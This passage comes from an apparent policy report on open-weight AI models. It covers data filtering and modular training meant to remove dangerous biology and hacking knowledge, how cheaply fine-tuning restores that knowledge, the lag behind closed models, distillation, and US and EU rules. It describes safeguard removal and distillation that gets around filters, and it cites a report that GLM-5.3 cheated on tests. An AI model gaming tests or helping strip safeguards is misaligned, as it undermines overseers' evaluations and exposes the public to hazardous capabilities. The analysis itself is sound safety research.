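| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering and RMU (million tokens) | Filtering and suppression (million tokens) | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
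| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. But a 20-fold increase can still leave a small total, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the about 20 billion on which Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model.

Glarou and Jaggi also compared suppression with a more precise filter, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). It removes individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, this filter raised the retraining needed to about twice that of ordinary filtering, compared with a 20-fold increase from suppression. After longer retraining, however, the two methods performed about equally on medical exam questions.

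Suppression worsened performance on neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, it raised loss on biology questions by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 0.44. Loss rose much less on other general subjects.

### Training in separable parts

Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, a classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' project caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A more lenient filter would keep more useful text but also let more dangerous text through.

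Shilov and colleagues deal with this by confining the dangerous knowledge instead of excluding it:

1. They reserve a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change.
3. On some of the ordinary text, they switch the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
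4. The remaining text, which nobody has labelled with confidence, can change all the weights.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the reserved weights become specialised, so dangerous text without a label still mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

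They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Retraining restored that knowledge in 350 steps, the same number as for a model trained with a strict filter. Separable parts coped better than filtering with labelling errors and kept more knowledge of related subjects such as medicine, but they required about 5% more computing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. This appears to be the work that Amodei mentioned as a way to make open models safer. The researchers, mainly from AE Studio with two from Anthropic, added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can include or leave out each of the four, so one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

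They measured how much a model knew with a "compute ratio":

*compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / that model's full training*

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When the researchers labelled only half the data, their method brought the ratio for unwanted subjects down to 0.60, while filtering left it at 0.85. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally. Even a ratio of 0.60 is far from total ignorance, partly because a model that has learned general English can predict much of a virology paper.

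A developer could leave the virology module out of an open release and keep the full version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. It would then have to protect the full version from theft, as it would any closed model.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and both filtering and modules removed knowledge more effectively as the models grew. However, their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of data, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

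*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a version for models that have already finished their main training. Developers would add new parts to the model, move the dangerous knowledge into them, and then remove those parts. They would also use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the original weights, so the move evidently leaves some of the knowledge behind.

### Protein models trained without viruses

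Some developers already filter the training data for specialised biological models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left out a large set of viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

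Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested how well filtering out viral data works by training models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Larger models are normally much better at predicting the effects of mutations. Without viral data, they gained only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins but 99% of it on other proteins. The filter therefore worked as intended, and its effect was stronger in larger models.

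Excluding proteins from the training data was also cheap to undo. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive retraining of the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. This excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because leaving one family of viruses out of the training data had little effect on a model's performance on others. A model trained without a family apparently can't easily infer its proteins from the others. But nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public, so such controls would work best for new data.

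The study measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to make a dangerous virus. The researchers note that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model.

### How far the results agree

All four of these studies retrained models after filtering alone, but they measured very different barriers:

| Study | Model size (weights) | What the filter removed | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
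| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Knowledge related to biological threats | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | Caught up after 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medical documents | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Caught up within 1.4 billion tokens |

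The first and third figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in large part because the studies set different targets. O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer questions correctly, while Glarou and Jaggi's only had to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. Protein data differs from both because its tokens are not words.

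Counting steps can be just as misleading. O'Brien and colleagues used smaller steps, so their 10,000 steps of retraining covered only about three times as many tokens as Shilov and colleagues' 350. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The evidence on model size is mixed too. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was harder to undo in larger models, while Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as models grew. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model in any of these experiments, so nobody can confidently extend either trend to the leading open-weight models.

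### Biology and computer security

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked for facts related to biological threats but has been less effective at preventing toxic language in other studies. A model needs specific information to explain a laboratory method but not to produce toxic language.

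Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised, and a model can program, translate or tutor well without it. But Roland and colleagues point out that some of this knowledge is also needed to make vaccines, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, limiting a model's ability in medicine also made it worse at biology. A developer can accept this loss in a general model, especially if vaccine researchers can get another version. The need for data is also a greater barrier in biology, since some of the most dangerous information may be scarce or unpublished.

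In computer security, useful and harmful knowledge are much harder to separate. A programmer who knows that a program must check a message's length before copying it into memory also knows to look for programs that skip this check. If a developer removed everything that could help an attacker find such flaws, the model would be worse at writing safe code and repairing old code. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as a case where it is still unclear whether filtering can work.

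Roland and colleagues isolated a cybersecurity module, but they trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers. The rest of the model still learned from ordinary code. Their result shows that developers can isolate a model's knowledge of the academic literature on security, which is easier than removing its ability to find a flaw in a program.

Kimi K3.1 Pro still has considerable hacking ability, even though Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training. Removing more data would probably also remove some of the programming skill that makes people want the model.

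## How long a capability stays out of public models

Once a comparable public model exists, restrictions on a closed model are as pointless as limits built into published weights. A closed developer such as Anthropic therefore decides what the public can do with AI only until an open-weight model catches up.

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare before everyone else has similar ones. Researchers' estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

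### Four months or eight

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this score to measure the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of the time was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

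The result depends a good deal on what "significantly" means. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the other model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper estimated a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

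Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on a set of mathematics problems from a Stanford competition. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. Someone who used only the mathematics problems would find almost no lag. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

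*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in a larger comparison. It covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open model reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers had trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones.

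The private figure could be somewhat too high, though. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers sometimes make a model perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on servers it set up itself. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access may have raised the scores of closed models.

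UK AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of older closed models. On short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going over many steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests. Lee and Barry combined several hacking benchmarks and applied the result to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026).

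| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 with a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | All fields; hacking alone | 6 months; 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
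| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Index of many benchmarks, on release day | 64 days |

### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka's figure is so much lower partly because he measured the lag on the day Moonshot published the weights, when the lag is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the same comparison gave a lag of 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since Moonshot's release.

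If a new open model arrives every *T* months, and each one is *L* months behind on its release day, then:

*average lag = L + T/2*

With *L* at two months and *T* at six, the lag climbs from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. This makes Raschka's 64 days and Edwards and Emberson's four months look less contradictory, since Edwards and Emberson averaged over every day. In reality several developers publish models, so the lag does not usually reach eight months.

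All these estimates count from when a closed model becomes available to customers or testers. Developers have often had the model for some time by then, and they keep some models to themselves. The time from when a capability first exists to when it appears in public weights is therefore longer than the published estimates, and outsiders cannot measure how much longer.

The delay is also measured only up to the release of the weights, which may be long before most people can run them. A criminal who rents a server gets a capability sooner than one with a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

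Every comparison in the table is between open models and closed models that already existed. Someone planning defences wants to know when an open model will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. If the lag stays constant, the past comparisons also answer that question, but a closed developer that makes an unusually large advance may keep its lead for longer.

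Models with the same score may also not be equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it caused a sensation in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. None of these estimates covers help with biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to anything except hacking.

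People often confuse the lag between open and closed models with the lag between Chinese and American ones. They differ because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so a ban that removed every Chinese model would have lengthened the open-model lag by about three months on Raschka's measure.

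### Whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI measured an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The LessWrong analysis also found that the gap had grown since its low point around the release of R1. In hacking, however, UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data, also reported a narrowing and put the gap at four to eight months.

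These findings could all be right, because open developers may have caught up in hacking while falling behind in other fields. But the differences between years are about as large as those between methods, so planning on either trend would be unwise. A government could use four to eight months as a working assumption for general ability, though the lag on a particular task may be shorter.

### The 32-step network

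Results on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that UK AISI uses to test hacking, trace one capability from closed models to an open one. Claude Mythos Preview was apparently the first model to complete all 32 steps, in tests that UK AISI reported in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of the institute's attack simulations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April.

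On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had succeeded in one of ten attempts, days before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for publishing the weights. So about three months passed between the first report that a closed model could do this and the first report that a soon-to-be-public one could. That happens to agree with Raschka's estimate that Kimi K3 is 95 days behind on general ability, which is the time between GPT-5.5's release on 23 April and the 27 July deadline.

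The interval is good evidence that restricting access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could not have kept this ability from the public for long. By July, people without an OpenAI or Anthropic account were about to get a model that could sometimes carry out the whole attack.

This is weaker evidence about when open models matched closed ones, because Kimi K3 had not matched them. The two best closed models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. The lag was three months if the capability is finishing at least once in ten attempts, but it was still growing in July if the capability is finishing more than half the time.

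How much reliability matters depends on the target. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker can afford many failures at these prices. In a defended network, however, each failure might alert the security staff, so the closed models' greater reliability would matter much more.

The exact date of a first success also depends partly on luck. If UK AISI had run a slightly weaker model a few more times, the first completion for either kind of model might have come earlier.

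Other attack tests give different intervals. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

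On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. The next open model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Anthropic ran the benchmark on it and counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six in 410 could easily be chance. Anthropic has a reason to emphasise the strength of such models because it wants limits on them, but it was also admitting that a competitor had matched one of its best-known models within a few months.

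### Published methods

Open developers can catch up faster when somebody explains the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same, along with a paper describing how it had trained the model. The LessWrong analysis puts this lag at 4.3 months.

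DeepSeek started with a model that had finished its main training. It had the model answer each mathematics problem several times, and a program checked the final answers. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to this score:

*score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. In DeepSeek's paper, this kind of training raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%.

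Other researchers began to reproduce DeepSeek's method within days. A group at Berkeley used it to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30. Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not published with the weights and the description of the method.

Without the missing details, the published method worked less well. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied it to a medium-sized model, which scored 30 on the same exam, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for that model. The team worked out several corrections, reached 50 with about half as much training as DeepSeek, and published its corrections, code and data in March 2025. Withholding the details had therefore delayed a capable competitor by about two months.

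Selling access to a new capability shows competitors that it is possible, even if the developer hides how it works. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 extended its lead somewhat, but competitors could tell from the model itself that long reasoning worked, so they knew what to look for.

### Cheaper training

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability in language models about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. Some later estimates are about sixfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a capability that needs *C₀* can be had for *C₁* is:

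*t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log r*

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, and after about 1.3 years if *r* is 6. Leading open developers can already afford training runs of nearly 10^25 FLOP. Edwards and Emberson's data include an estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Better training methods alone reduce the need for computing power too slowly to explain why the lag researchers observe is so short. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, writes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. A developer with a tenth of the computing power would be 15 to 25 months behind if it had to wait for better methods to make up the difference, but the estimates in the table are all eight months or less.

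Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with a score of 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5. In that time, better methods would normally have cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3.

Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and the two scores are uncertain by several points, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Moonshot may have found unusually efficient methods, or trained its model more narrowly for benchmarks. Open developers may also get some of the benefit of closed developers' spending by distilling the closed models.

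### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's strong model and trains its own model to predict the answers, word by word. This works best when the answers include the strong model's reasoning or the steps it took with tools. The developer saves the computing power that the other company used to find good solutions by trial and error.

DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how much distillation can help. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model with its own trial-and-error method, and the model scored 47.0% on the mathematics exam. The same starting model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead. The distillation used only about 800,000 examples, from a model DeepSeek owned and could question freely.

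Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (Reuters, in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That is about 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used, so the exchanges could have made a real difference if the attribution is correct. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how many were useful, or how much any model improved because of them.

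VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had accused Moonshot in July, said the model it had copied was Anthropic's Fable.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer could improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers. Outsiders can't check either one, because Moonshot has not published its training data and the American companies have not published the logs behind their accusations.

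The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was much closer to American models on general tests than on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters may explain the difference. They block advanced questions about attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of how to answer them. If so, a closed developer can lengthen the lag in a dangerous field by refusing to answer questions about it, even though it cannot stop distillation altogether.

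This is only a reasonable guess, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into coding. GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later also suggest that any such advantage didn't last long, unless Z.AI had found a way around the filters that Moonshot hadn't.

People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. In April 2026 a White House memorandum stated that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and seem comparable only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true until a few months earlier, and cited the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can surpass its teacher if the developer then trains it by trial and error, since the copied answers are only a starting point.

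### Delays in late 2026

If open developers depend on closed models' answers and on scarce chips, governments and companies may be able to lengthen the lag by cutting off access to either. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that this had begun to happen, according to The Business Times.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that new American restrictions on overseas data centres could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model is meant to have about 3 trillion weights.

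A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases, usually six months, could grow to 12 or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. By the earlier formula, if each new model were still two months behind on release day, a 12-month interval would raise the average lag from five months to eight, and the lag would reach 14 months just before the next release. The lag would grow less if another open developer published a better model in the meantime.

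Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows the later stages of training, and so slows the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on computing power slow the very large training runs that a new flagship needs. He expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said the effect would vary because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Several of those other developers already work with Huawei's chips, and Chan thinks the pressure could eventually make Chinese developers harder to restrict.

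The evidence for the delays is thin. It comes from a few unnamed people, and most of the important claims rest on only one of them. Z.AI and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. VOA added analysts' opinions but repeated the Reuters account of the delays, so it does not independently confirm them. Kimi K4's delay also depends on a complete loss of overseas computing, which had not happened.

The people who spoke to Reuters may well be telling the truth about the dates and still be wrong about the cause. A model with 3 trillion weights is four times the size of the one behind Z.AI's current releases, and large training runs are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Someone inside a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame the US government. American developers also have an interest in saying that competitors copied them and that their own countermeasures now work.

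The reports still deserve to be taken seriously, because the account from inside Moonshot is quite detailed and is awkward for the company. It implies that Moonshot was distilling American models after all. The same person said that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If so, a company that protects its own model gains less than it hoped, since a developer can use whichever strong model has the weakest protection.

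The measured lag had not yet grown in a way that would confirm the reports. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, two months after Anthropic described its countermeasures. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the week of the Reuters report, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Neither release is much evidence about the next generation of flagships, which need far more computing power. Comparing GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 with the closed models of their time, on both private and public tests, will be a better check than the companies' claims.

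## What laws and export rules can reach

Open developers seem to catch up more slowly when they lose access to chips or to closed models' answers, and governments can influence both. Governments can also make rules about how developers train and release models, who hosts them and what people do with them. Publishing the weights changes what each kind of rule can achieve:

| Point | What a government can do | What changes when the weights are public |
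|---|---|---|
| Training | Require developers to report and test large training runs | The rules reach the original developer, but hardly anyone who fine-tunes the model later |
| Release | Require tests, or delay the release | This is the last chance to keep the model from the public |
| Hosting | Make companies that offer the model check their customers, or stop offering it | There may be dozens of hosts in many countries, and people with their own servers don't need one |
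| Use | Forbid harmful uses, or keep a model out of sensitive places | The law still applies, but no developer can see the use and report it |
| Chips | Control who can buy or rent large numbers of chips | The limits can slow down the next model, but running an existing one takes only a few chips |

In June 2026 the American government showed how much power it has over a closed model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal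 agencies two weeks later. Fable 5 came back within days of that decision.

One letter had cut off everyone's access to two models. A similar letter from the Chinese government to Moonshot could have shut down the company's own service, but it could not have disabled the downloaded copies of its models.

### The European exemption

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

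Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, on the reasoning that people who can download a model, with a description of its design and how to use it, already have much of the information the documentation would contain. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary, because people cannot learn about either from the weights.

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if some commercial users need a separate one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is under the MIT licence, so it should qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 probably don't, because Moonshot and Mistral require separate agreements from some companies that sell access to their models.

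A model loses the exemption entirely if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whether or not the weights are public.

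Some of these duties make little sense after publication. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer will often not hear about an incident involving someone else's copy. Testing and risk reduction are still useful, but only if the developer does them before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would remove the official download page and perhaps the best-known copies. A fine is a more credible threat, at least against a developer that does business in Europe. Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle the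 risks of open-weight models.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its "provider" under the AI Act and take on a provider's duties for the modification. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Kimi K2.5 is a useful example, because Epoch AI has estimated its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below 10^25, so there is no presumption of systemic risk, even though the model scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The line for modifiers is:

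*5.8 × 10^24 / 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP*

Suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempts to restore missing knowledge. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time, so:

*6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP*

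This person could do more than 30,000 times as much training before becoming a provider, whether they fine-tuned the model to translate hospital leaflets or to answer questions about pathogens.

The threshold sensibly spares the hospital a frontier developer's paperwork, which it could hardly manage. It also covers companies that largely remake a model. Anysphere, which built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, would become a provider in Europe if its own training had passed 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the amount of computing is a very poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous, since people can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

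Other laws still apply to people who modify published models. Hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whatever model someone uses, and the AI Act has separate rules for AI products in fields such as hiring and medicine. That leaves a gap for people who share a modified model without selling a product or committing an obvious crime.

### The American testing framework

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asked developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. The framework is voluntary. It has not been published, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings.

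Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using benchmarks that may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it.

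The framework excludes open models and says it does not restrict them after release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls this a setback for Amodei, who wants tests for both open and closed models. This is odd from a safety point of view, because the government reviews models that developers could still fix or withdraw later, but skips open models, which they could not.

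There are some reasons for leaving open models out of the review. The most capable models are closed, so a new danger will probably appear in one of them first. Moonshot and Alibaba would also gain nothing from joining a voluntary scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A review that applied only to American open models might push some users towards Chinese ones.

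But these reasons do not apply to an American developer about to publish an open-weight model near the frontier. Officials seem to have recognised this. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they told companies at the same August meeting that they might add open-weight models later, though they did not commit to doing so.

Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that on the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. But Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

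OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. If the findings stay secret, the review may help the government, but hospitals and power companies will learn nothing from it.

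On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a lighter approach than the June order. The companies' controls are supposed to monitor models during training and deployment, but a developer that publishes its models cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

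The government can test a published model without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it needs staff to do the testing. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI to include "super intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

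### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send many countries the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have reason to smuggle weights when better ones were free. The control would therefore have loosened whenever a stronger open model came out, including one from China. The officials who wrote it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

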